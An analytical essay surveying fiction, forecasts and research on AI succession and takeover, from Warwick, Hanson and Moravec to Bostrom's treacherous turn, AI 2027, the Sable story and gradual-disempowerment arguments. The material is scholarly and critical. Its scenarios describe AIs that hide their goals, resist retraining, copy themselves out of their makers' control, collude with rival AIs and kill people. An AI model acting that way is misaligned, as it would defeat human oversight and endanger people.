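In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, predicts that machines will succeed humanity, a future he dreads. He thinks humanity will soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". Companies will automate because it pays, he argues, and arms races will push armies to give their weapons more freedom to act. The machines needn't begin with any wish to take over, because among those that modify themselves, any that acquire something like a will to survive will be harder to switch off. Machines can also enlarge their minds almost without limit and spread through places in space that people can't reach.

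According to the blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and be more intelligent than people in ten to fifty years. No robot had a cat's brain power by 2002, but the period for the second prediction runs to 2047, close to Moravec's dates.

The reviewer John Durant caught Warwick claiming that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him that it was the better player. That is a silly claim about a chess program, but Warwick's argument from profit and arms races doesn't depend on it. Durant also held that computers are expressions of human power, since people use them and not the other way round. This was true of the computers of 1997, but it has little bearing on machines that can operate without users.

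Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, argued that people could fight rebellious machines with other machines, and that an AI gone wrong would be no worse than a human maniac. Moravec similarly relies on law-abiding companies to suppress rogues. The comparison with a maniac is less reassuring, because an AI, unlike a person, could copy itself.

Durant also wondered why Warwick continued his research if he believed all this. A partial answer is that, if Warwick is right about the incentives, his resignation would have changed very little.

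### Hanson's copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a different kind of successor in *The Age of Em* (2016). In his scenario, nobody has yet built AGI, but sometime in the next century or so engineers learn to scan human brains and make *whole brain emulations*, which Bostrom also considered. Hanson calls these minds "ems". He takes their invention as given and uses mainstream science, especially economics, to work out the consequences.

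Most features of the em scenario follow from the ability to copy ems, which are emulations of human brains. When an employer needs another good lawyer, someone can copy an existing one. If that copy asks for much more than it costs to run, another copy will do the work for less. Competition therefore pushes wages down to near subsistence, which for an em mainly means the cost of its hardware and energy. Ems work largely in virtual reality and live in a few hot, dense cities. Most are "spurs", short-lived copies made for a single task.

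A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it experiences nearly three years in a calendar day. Hanson suggests that the em economy might double every month. At that rate, it would be about 4,100 times larger after one year and nearly 17 million times larger after two. He thinks the whole era might therefore last only a year or two by the calendar, whereas the plan of Gordon's commandos takes three generations. Ems would experience that year or two as one or two thousand years.

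Biological people also retire in this world, but they live on returns from their investments in the em economy instead of a state pension. They own a share of a civilisation that they can no longer understand or run. The sociologist Steve Fuller called this arrangement "trans-species paternalism".

The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and argued that employers would copy the most docile, robot-like people. Hanson rejected both criticisms. Seth Baum, lead author of the paper on civilisation's long-term trajectories, praised the book for its detail and its use of social science, but thought that other authors would reach different conclusions from the same starting point. That seems right, because Hanson bases a long chain of inferences on an invention that nobody has made, and small changes near the start could alter the result substantially.

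An em, or emulation of a human brain, is software, so a civilisation run by ems is ruled by machines. But an accurate em would remember a human childhood and might not think humanity had been replaced.

### Phoenix and the Great Divides

Two of the other year-3000 scenarios also end with artificial life that people no longer control. Jerome Glenn was the principal author of both.

In "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix", people do most of the damage themselves. Terrorists use stolen radioactive waste, small nuclear wars follow, and poisons made with nanotechnology and biotechnology ruin the ecosystems that support life in much of Europe and Asia. Crime networks in the United States lose control of agents designed to attack particular genes, which they were using to keep migrants out. Self-replicating nanotechnology turns large areas into grey wasteland. After a series of earthquakes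 in the twenty-second century, groups in the safer regions create artificial life forms to manage energy, food, water and telecommunications. These life forms restore some order, while many surviving humans escape into drugs and cybersex. By the twenty-fourth century no biological humans are left. In 3000 a system of robots, computers and networks is preparing to leave the solar system to look for other life.

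Glenn changed the ending after the panel saw the draft, in which humanity disappeared as a biological life form and "evolved into" the machines. One panel member predicted that linked AI systems would recognise *Homo sapiens* as the only threat to their progress, and added, "We will not know what hit us." In the version that Gordon and Glenn published, the artificial life forms "may well have" decided that people were a threat and killed the last of them before they knew what hit them. The same machines set out for the stars in both versions, but the versions differ on Bostrom's question of whether humanity turned into its successors or died and left them behind.

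One member of the panel gave this story a high probability, and another called it "complete nonsense". A third asked why the collapse should end in extinction instead of a return to the Stone Age. This is a good objection to most of the plot, since war and disease would have to reach every isolated community to cause extinction. Deliberate killing would explain the extinction better, but Glenn says only that it may have happened.

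"The Great Divides" is much gentler. Fear of AI and self-replicating technology sets off a religious backlash, and international agreements divide the world into zones. "Standard humans" keep their natural brains, pray, practise yoga, talk to dolphins and mostly give up meat. "Con-techs", short for conscious-technology beings, merge with their machines. A con-tech can listen to a nearby bird, attend a simulated trial of Socrates and keep company with someone far away, all at once. Most con-techs eventually leave Earth.

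After several hundred years of uneasy coexistence, the con-techs create artificial life with no biological parts. One early kind hunts down biological and nanotechnological agents that terrorists have left behind. It works so well that research speeds up, and by 3000 neither standard humans nor con-techs can comprehend the variety of forms. Some secretly live alongside standard humans and occasionally make objects seem alive, which strengthens the humans' belief that nature is full of spirits. People think the artificial life forms also help keep the peace.

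The standard humans believe they have stayed outside the machine world, but machines are quietly encouraging their religion. They have kept their way of life but do not seem to fully control their own beliefs.

One panel member called this the most realistic of the six scenarios. Another asked who it was for, and whether people in Mozambique or Bangladesh would get to choose a side. The most serious objection concerned the survival of standard humans. A panel member pointed out that people would happily exterminate mosquitoes if they could, and that more advanced beings might feel the same about people. Glenn's con-techs tolerate standard humans because they respect the search for enlightenment, but he gives no comparable reason for the artificial life forms, which nobody controls, to tolerate them.

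### Joining the machines

If people become part of the machines, there may be no separate group left to overthrow. The panel member who thought merger more likely than Gordon's revolt also said that people were already merging with machines. Moravec points to pacemakers, artificial hearts and hearing aids as early signs. In his most extreme scenario, a robot surgeon works down through a conscious patient's brain, simulating each layer before removing it, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

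Merging with machines need not go that far. Another panel member observed that people long ago gave up large canine teeth for stone axes, and saw no reason to fit all future intelligence into "a piece of jellyware". Gordon's people also become cyborgs, but only after fighting a war. The panel member's version seems more likely at the start, since people already accept implants for ordinary medical reasons and few would see a hearing aid as giving in to machines.

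Some people will refuse conversion, as Glenn's standard humans do, and live beside neighbours far more powerful than themselves. Moravec worries about this enough to banish the most radical converts from Earth in his scenario. He expects that outlawing conversion would drive some people to convert secretly, with "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found them.

Speed is also a problem for merger. If electronic minds run a thousand times faster than neurons, as Hanson supposes, the biological part of a merged person will be far slower than the rest, and anyone who has to compete for a living will be tempted to do without it. Merger might then end in replacement, though each step would be voluntary. Whether that is better than outright replacement depends on how much of the original person survives the upgrades.

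### Whether succession is a loss

Moravec does not think replacement by machines would be a disaster, because he sees the machines as humanity's children. He expects them to grow out of human work, learn human skills and share human goals, and parents want their children to surpass them. One serious argument for the comparison is that every generation already dies and leaves the world to others who will live differently, and few people think this makes history a disaster. People also pass on much of what they value, including science, music and ideas of fairness, by teaching rather than through genes. If machines can carry these on and enjoy them, objecting to what the machines are made of looks like prejudice.

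In high school, Moravec asked a fellow student at what point a person's humanness would disappear if their neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. Nobody can name the neuron, but a gradual change can still produce a real difference, just as day and night differ even though nobody can name the minute when one becomes the other. The thought experiment makes it hard to insist on biology for its own sake, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine has whatever makes a human life valuable.

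The first objection to Moravec is that the successors might not feel anything. One of Gordon's readers remarked that building a machine equivalent to the brain is different from getting it "to feel anything". If the successors feel nothing, they could fill the galaxy with art and exploration and none of it would matter to anyone. When Platt raised this problem, Moravec replied that if a robot seemed conscious and claimed to be, nobody could prove it wasn't. But he also thinks programmers could make a robot behave this way. A robot built to claim consciousness would do so whether or not it was conscious, so its claim is very weak evidence.

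How machines inherit the world also matters. Children can normally flourish without their parents dying or the rest of the family remaining childless. If the artificial life forms in Phoenix killed the last people, those people suffered a terrible wrong, however splendid the machines became. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wanted to give everyone a pension, but he was proposing to end human dominance on behalf of billions of people, most of whom had never heard of the idea and would probably have voted against it.

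*Many Zeros Ahead*, a short piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes a gentler version in which the robots don't kill people. They form their own society and protect people as an endangered species, but people lose the motivation to live and eventually die out. The robots go on to invent a time machine that can fetch objects from the future, and they are very proud of what they learn about their descendants. Then they bring back the statue of a great military leader from a million years ahead and find that it is a six-foot cockroach. Disheartened, they dismantle their machines.

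The weak point in Moravec's comparison is that a successor need not resemble its predecessor. He expects machines to share human goals, but he also says that the laws built into the Exes will matter less as they redesign themselves, and that survival will ultimately decide which principles last. He hopes decency will last because trustworthy beings find more partners. That might well preserve honesty in business, but it is harder to see why it would preserve a love of music or concern for anyone too weak to be a useful partner.

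Replacement isn't a loss merely because the successors are machines. Hanson's ems would be the easiest to accept as heirs, if they feel anything, because they start with human memories and attachments, although a short working life at subsistence pay is a poor future. Glenn's artificial life forms would be much harder to accept. The strongest practical objection is that extinction is permanent, while nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything. People who delay the handover can still make it later. People would go on dying during the delay, and some other catastrophe could end civilisation first, but a handover to successors who feel nothing would leave no one who could regret it.

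## Sudden takeover in later risk analysis

Moravec's machines take over in stages that anyone could watch. The panel member who wrote "We will not know what hit us" in response to Phoenix expected a much quicker takeover. This person found the outcome credible but the date centuries too late, and predicted it for the twenty-first century, perhaps within a few decades, once AI systems had begun to create more advanced generations of themselves. Another reader of the same draft asked where machines would get a need for self-preservation. The Millennium Project printed the two comments a few lines apart without further discussion.

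Later writers on risk turned the first comment into an argument. In their scenario, software quickly becomes far more capable than people and has different goals. It hides those goals until it is strong enough to take control, and after that nobody can reverse the result.

### The intelligence explosion

By 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had concluded that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). A capable enough machine could design a better one, he wrote, and an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity, so he thought the important thing was to give the machines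 the aim of serving people.

Good (1966) put the argument more exactly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building one early. In *The coming technological singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought Good had missed the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

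Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, tried to explain how slow progress could turn abrupt. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) he compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. Each fission in a pile of uranium sets off, on average, *k* more. If *k* is just under 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is just over 1 the reaction grows until something stops it. Suppose that each improvement to an AI makes *k* further improvements possible. With *k* at 0.9994, a single improvement leads in the end to this many:

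1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

Then progress stops. With *k* at 1.0006 the sum has no limit, yet someone inspecting the two systems beforehand might see hardly any difference. (A total of 1,667 improvements is not very reassuring either.)

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the argument. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, covers his reasoning about speed, which rests on a simple relation:

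rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort, so each gain in intelligence helps produce further gains. He also expects recalcitrance to fall. He concludes that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he can't rule out decades.

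The feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. If recalcitrance stays constant while effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even though a superhuman researcher is doing the work. Nobody has measured which of these holds, because those systems don't exist yet. Grace doesn't think Bostrom's argument for a fast rise works. She points out elsewhere that people who invest money also get more money to invest, yet they get steady growth. One reader replied that modern economic growth would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky himself calls the question an open problem.

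If this premise is false, machines may still overtake people, but over decades and with many developers at a similar level. People would have time to notice problems and respond. If it is true, a takeover still doesn't necessarily follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, considers AI that packs a century of technological progress into a few years. It lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-backed dictatorships among the results, both of which people could bring about with fully obedient machines.

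### Concealment while weak

A fast, highly intelligent AI that shared people's goals would have no reason to overthrow them, so the argument for a hostile takeover needs a premise about goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the thesis that a system's abilities largely don't determine its final goals, so a very intelligent machine could want almost anything. Bostrom's answer to the panel member who asked about self-preservation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Survival is one of those means, because an AI that no longer exists can't achieve much. If developers can reliably give AI the aim of serving people, as Good hoped, the premise about goals fails and so does the case for a hostile takeover, however fast the intelligence explosion is.

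Developers would presumably check such a system before releasing it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's book, tells a story about why checking might not help. In the story, driverless cars crash and military drones kill innocent people. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. For years the evidence supports the view that smarter AI is safer. Then a team builds a general intelligence, tests it on an isolated computer, finds it helpful and sensible, and releases it.

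An AI that expects people to shut it down if it misbehaves has a good reason to behave well while it is weak. It turns on them when it no longer needs their approval. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*, and he doesn't think it requires a plan made in advance. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might do so honestly for years, by giving good answers and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better. In another variant, the AI misbehaves on purpose so that the engineers will shut it down, draw the wrong lesson, and put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

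This premise is hard to test because an honest system and a patient dishonest one would both behave well. Evidence has to come from other sources, such as inspection of the system's internal workings. The premise would be false if researchers could read those workings well enough, or if AI systems tended to attempt a takeover too early. A clumsy attempt by a weak system would do limited damage and warn everyone, so the takeover would not be secret and would probably fail.

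### Decisive strategic advantage

In a sudden takeover, the AI has to win once it stops hiding. In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reader gives Bostrom's definition of a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". *Superintelligence 8*, another of Grace's posts, describes how an AI might get one. People build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and acquires whatever skills it lacks. It then prepares in secret, escaping human control if necessary, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove the opposition. Useful skills include strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom calls such a skill a superpower only if the AI has substantially more of it than the rest of civilisation combined.

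The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence converts into power so readily. Bostrom thinks an AI might be to people what people are to mice. Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant to a mouse. Mice have done perfectly well even though elephants have much bigger brains.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), worked through an example in the discussion under Grace's post, starting with a project that has a budget of a billion dollars. If AI makes the project a thousand times more productive, it is still smaller than the world's armed forces. If AI makes it ten thousand times more productive, it has a modest fraction of world output. Long before the project could seize everyone else's assets, someone with an army would be more likely to seize the project's. Christiano made an exception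 for a rapid jump that took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as a special case. The premise of a sudden takeover therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, because without a sudden jump a project would probably not gain a decisive advantage.

Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Critics replied that smallpox and local allies were largely responsible. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge by the end. *AI 2027*, a later scenario on which he was lead author, describes something close to this.

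Whether one system pulls ahead of all the others also matters. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky expects a single project to leap ahead within weeks or hours. Hanson expects progress to come from many separate innovations that spread between firms, so that the whole economy accelerates together. If Hanson is right, machines might still end up running civilisation, as his ems do, but no single system could control the rest. Good (1962) proposed having a single machine, under the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict.

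### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, gave the argument dates and characters. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material as a story. It combines two kinds of writing that are usually better kept apart. The month-by-month plot is a scenario, but the authors also forecast that superhuman AI will have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. (They have since revised their dates.)

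*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal one of them, Agent-2. By the middle of the year, OpenBrain has a "progress multiplier" of 10, meaning its methods improve ten times as fast as with human researchers alone. In September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 cares about succeeding at its work and gaining influence, but not about the rules OpenBrain tried to instil. It hides this and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. An older model and some worried researchers find signs, but not proof, that Agent-4 is lying. Someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do with China only a couple of months behind.

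In the *race* ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5. Agent-5 soon becomes indispensable to the company and the government. American and Chinese leaders, each afraid of the other, let their AI systems build weapons and fill special economic zones with robot factories. The two countries' systems then make a private deal and present it to the public as a peace treaty, enforced by a successor they design together. In 2030, when the robots can run the economy by themselves, that successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down survivors. The successor stores scans of human brains and breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices all day, approving of everything it does.

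In the *slowdown* ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches the system lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older system and builds new models that have to reason in readable English. The government pools the computing power of rival American companies to preserve the country's lead. The resulting superintelligence is loyal. It negotiates with a disloyal Chinese AI, which betrays its own government in return for a share of distant space. Robots again transform the economy, but this time people get rich. A small committee holds extraordinary power, which the story treats as a serious danger that happens not to materialise.

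Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend a slower path than the slowdown ending, which they don't recommend as a plan. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The essay that sets out the plan calls for an international deal and a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

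A common objection to the plot of AI 2027 is that it moves too fast. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and this takes computing power that OpenBrain can't multiply in a few months. Even a hundred thousand brilliant programmers would spend most of their time waiting if they had to share the same computers. AI 2027 says its forecast already accounts for this. In its scenario, some 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running in September 2027, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together they do the mental work of 15 million people, but research becomes only about fifty times faster because the shortage of computing power wastes most of that work.

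The discount is large, but the fiftyfold speedup is still a judgement. At that speed, OpenBrain makes a year of progress in a week. With a fivefold speedup it would need about ten weeks, and the committee could wait for better evidence before choosing. The race ending would then be harder to reach, since the people in it make mistakes largely because they decide in a hurry.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

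Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which reasons in a form that people can't read. Galvanic runs it overnight on an enormous amount of computing power to work on famous math problems. During the run, Sable works out that its next round of training could change what it wants, so it shapes its own thinking to prevent this, and in the morning its makers see a promising product.

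Galvanic rents Sable out to businesses, and Sable gets a copy of itself onto computers outside Galvanic's control. It acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know that they are working for an AI. It doesn't immediately build a cleverer version of itself, because it can't be sure that the new version would share its goals. Good noticed this problem in 1962, remarking that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

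Sable still needs people to keep the power on and make computer chips. It arranges the release of an engineered virus that seems to cause only a mild illness but later causes cancer. Desperate governments and companies turn to AI for treatments and give it more computers. Robots replace workers who are dead or too sick. Eventually Sable solves its problem about successors and becomes superintelligent. It builds microscopic machinery and uses the planet's resources for its own purposes, and the last people die.

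Scott Alexander, who is broadly sympathetic to the book, complained in a review that the overnight leap made the story more dramatic than it needed to be. Real systems might improve in smaller steps, and people could learn from smaller failures along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the plot only illustrates one way things could go. Someone playing a far stronger chess player can predict defeat without predicting the moves. They also say their case doesn't depend on a leap. However gradually AI improves, engineers must at some point move from systems too weak to kill everyone to systems strong enough to do it, and they can't rehearse that step under real conditions.

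The point about rehearsal is good, and it would apply to slow progress as much as to fast. The chess comparison is less convincing, because chess players start with the same pieces, while Sable starts with no body, no money and no legal right to anything. Even a grandmaster can lose to a child if he has only a king. The story has to show how Sable gets the resources it lacks, and most of the doubtful steps are in that part.

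### Beside the robot empire

| | Robot empire | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Centuries of robot rule before people revolt | Less than three years from the committee's decision to mass killing | No exact calendar, but well within a human lifetime |
| What people see | Robots openly hold high office | The robots and the treaty, but not the AI's goals | A plague and a helpful AI |
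| Attitude to people | Tolerance and some pity | Indifference, with a few people kept as scans | Indifference |
| Role of robots | They are the rulers | They make human labour unnecessary and help to kill survivors | They replace the workforce |
| Second attempt | People fight back and win | None after 2030 | None |

In both of the later stories, software gains power before robots matter much. Robots then end the AI's dependence on human labour, after which people are in mortal danger. Gordon's robots also become independent of human labour but go on tolerating people, perhaps because their makers gave them emotions. The AI systems in the later stories are largely indifferent to people and destroy them when they are in the way.

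Neither takeover is quite as sudden as the panel member expected. The killing is quick, but the preparation takes much longer, and much of it is public. Citizens in the race ending can see the robot factories being built. Most don't know whom the factories will serve, and the few who suspect can't persuade a government afraid of losing to China. Gordon's owners make a more innocent mistake when they connect their robots, and their descendants have centuries to reflect on it.

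The slowdown ending is the only later outcome in which people get another try, because they catch Agent-4 while they can still switch it off. Gordon's commandos succeed after centuries of robot rule, but only by keeping their plan secret from cleverer machines. In the race ending and in Sable's story, the more intelligent side keeps the secret, and for a much shorter time, which is easier to believe. But Agent-4 works among hundreds of thousands of copies of itself while an older model monitors it, and people catch it. They lose in the race ending because they carry on after finding out.

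## Gradual loss of human control

Agent-4 and Sable hide their goals, so the people in those stories have something to discover. Other writers think people could lose control of civilisation even without a hidden plan or a hostile machine. In *gradual disempowerment*, human influence shrinks step by step as institutions come to depend less on people.

### Butler and Wiener

The idea that humans could gradually lose control to machines is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to steam engines and pocket watches. He wrote that people were creating their own successors by making machines better and better at regulating themselves, and that people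 would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler expected domestication by machines to be comfortable. He thought people mostly treated their animals well, and even that meat-eating had added to the happiness of livestock. Machines would have good reason to treat people well too, because they would depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But he noticed that this protection might not last, because machines were already helping to make other machines. He joked that people would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". By 2200, Gordon's robots have long been copying themselves, and from then on people have little to rely on except the robots' goodwill.

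Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that is impossible, he says, people are already slaves. This goes too far, since people can't give up wheat either, and wheat doesn't control them. Dependence becomes a loss of control only when people can no longer change the decisions that matter to them. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* notes that Butler reused the piece in *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has banned machines.

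Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, thought computers had made Butler's prediction more serious. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a draughts program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that a fast machine can do damage before people work out what it is doing, even if they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs at maximum output could go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

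Wiener compared the problem to slavery. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. Such a slave never rebels and the master still owns him, but the master's decisions are no longer really his own. In a later book, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener warned people not to expect "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance, which is the kind of life Moravec imagines for a retired human race.

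A Millennium Project panel member passed on a similar worry by sending in the Unabomber's passage about humanity drifting into dependence on machines.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano doubted that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but he thinks people could lose control anyway. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether he decided well.

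Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure, because it is very good at trial and error. A police force with powerful AI might reduce reported crime by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Investors might own ever more valuable companies and try to use the profits to improve the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

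In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would notice some problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grow more complex, people would need AI to check the AI, and they would have to train the checkers on measurable targets too. Meanwhile, most people would be getting richer. Well-informed observers would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

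He adds a more violent ending, in which the gradual loss of control leads to a sudden one. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would pass their tests because good results earn them more influence. They would remain useful until people depended so heavily on automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a cascade of failures. Or, without any visible disaster, generals might one day find that their orders had no effect.

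Christiano's first ending depends on AI remaining better at hitting targets than at helping people think. If developers can train AI to give Bob honest help, he could use it to see through the manipulation. But people would have to do this early. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, it is too late, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

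### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch attributes the loss of control to competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct staff itself, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, and robotic factories that can build almost anything join them. Within a few years, these firms need no outside input, and most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

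At first, the companies in the "production web" produce large amounts of cheap goods. They are hard to sue because American competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs. The companies keep expanding until they have used up or ruined the farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't.

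Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Correcting one company's AI would be like distracting one walker. Critch wants developers to give AI systems better goals, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

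Critch's version is gradual only by comparison with Sable's. He later estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand over the Earth to AI and die out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Unlike the production web, this is a forecast, and it can be checked against events fairly soon.

The stories leave a large gap, because a fully automated company could still obey its shareholders, who need breathable air. Critch says the companies' real objectives are networks of numbers that nobody can read, tuned in the early days to reward productive business practices. If those objectives matched the owners' wishes, the owners could tell the companies to keep the air breathable, and obeying wouldn't necessarily slow the companies down. They might still lose to ruthless competitors if clean production cost more, so the owners would need laws that applied to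 everyone. Competition alone therefore isn't enough to cause extinction in Critch's stories, which also need companies that nobody can direct or governments that fail to agree on limits.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to run them, and will collapse if they starve those people or drive them away. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

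In the *economy*, people make and buy most things. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and can afford it because the customer is also paid to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people stop earning money from wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

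People might still live well on dividends or government payments while their share of economic power shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't secure even the basics, because automated industries outbid them for land and energy. Virtual entertainment might be almost free while food became unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models this second outcome as a separate route to catastrophe, in which displaced workers can't pay for what they need to survive.

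Wages could be a misleading warning sign. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that waited for them to fall would be acting late.

*Culture* has depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and circulate most of what people read and watch, an idea could flourish without benefiting the people exposed to it. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which will imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. However, people did most of the spreading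 because they found Sydney fascinating, so this is weak evidence that culture doesn't need people.

The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve as soldiers and police. Rulers who needed an educated workforce and a willing army had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Automated police would follow those orders, and automated surveillance might identify protest organisers before a crowd gathered.

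Political scientists already study *rentier states*, which get much of their money from a source such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing everyone else, and they tend to be less answerable to their people. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still staff the government. An automated state might also have started as a democracy, but its people might no longer staff the government.

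### An illustrative tax base

A small example with invented numbers shows how people could grow richer while losing leverage. Suppose a country has a national income of 100 and taxes all income at 30%. Most households live on wages and benefits, while a few people or companies own the machines. Machines later triple national income, but labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%.

| | Before | After |
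|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from machines and other property | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from machines and other property | 12 | 81 |
| Wage taxes as a share of revenue | 60% | 10% |
| Benefits paid to households | 10 | 60 |
| Wages after tax, plus benefits | 52 | 81 |

After automation, households have 56% more to spend, the government has three times the revenue, and nobody has lost the vote. But if the government cancels an election and half the workers go on strike, the strike costs it only 4.5 of its 90 units of revenue, or 5%. Before automation, the same strike would have cost it 9 of 30 units, or 30%. These figures count only lost wage taxes. Before automation, many machines would also have stopped without their operators, so the real difference would be larger.

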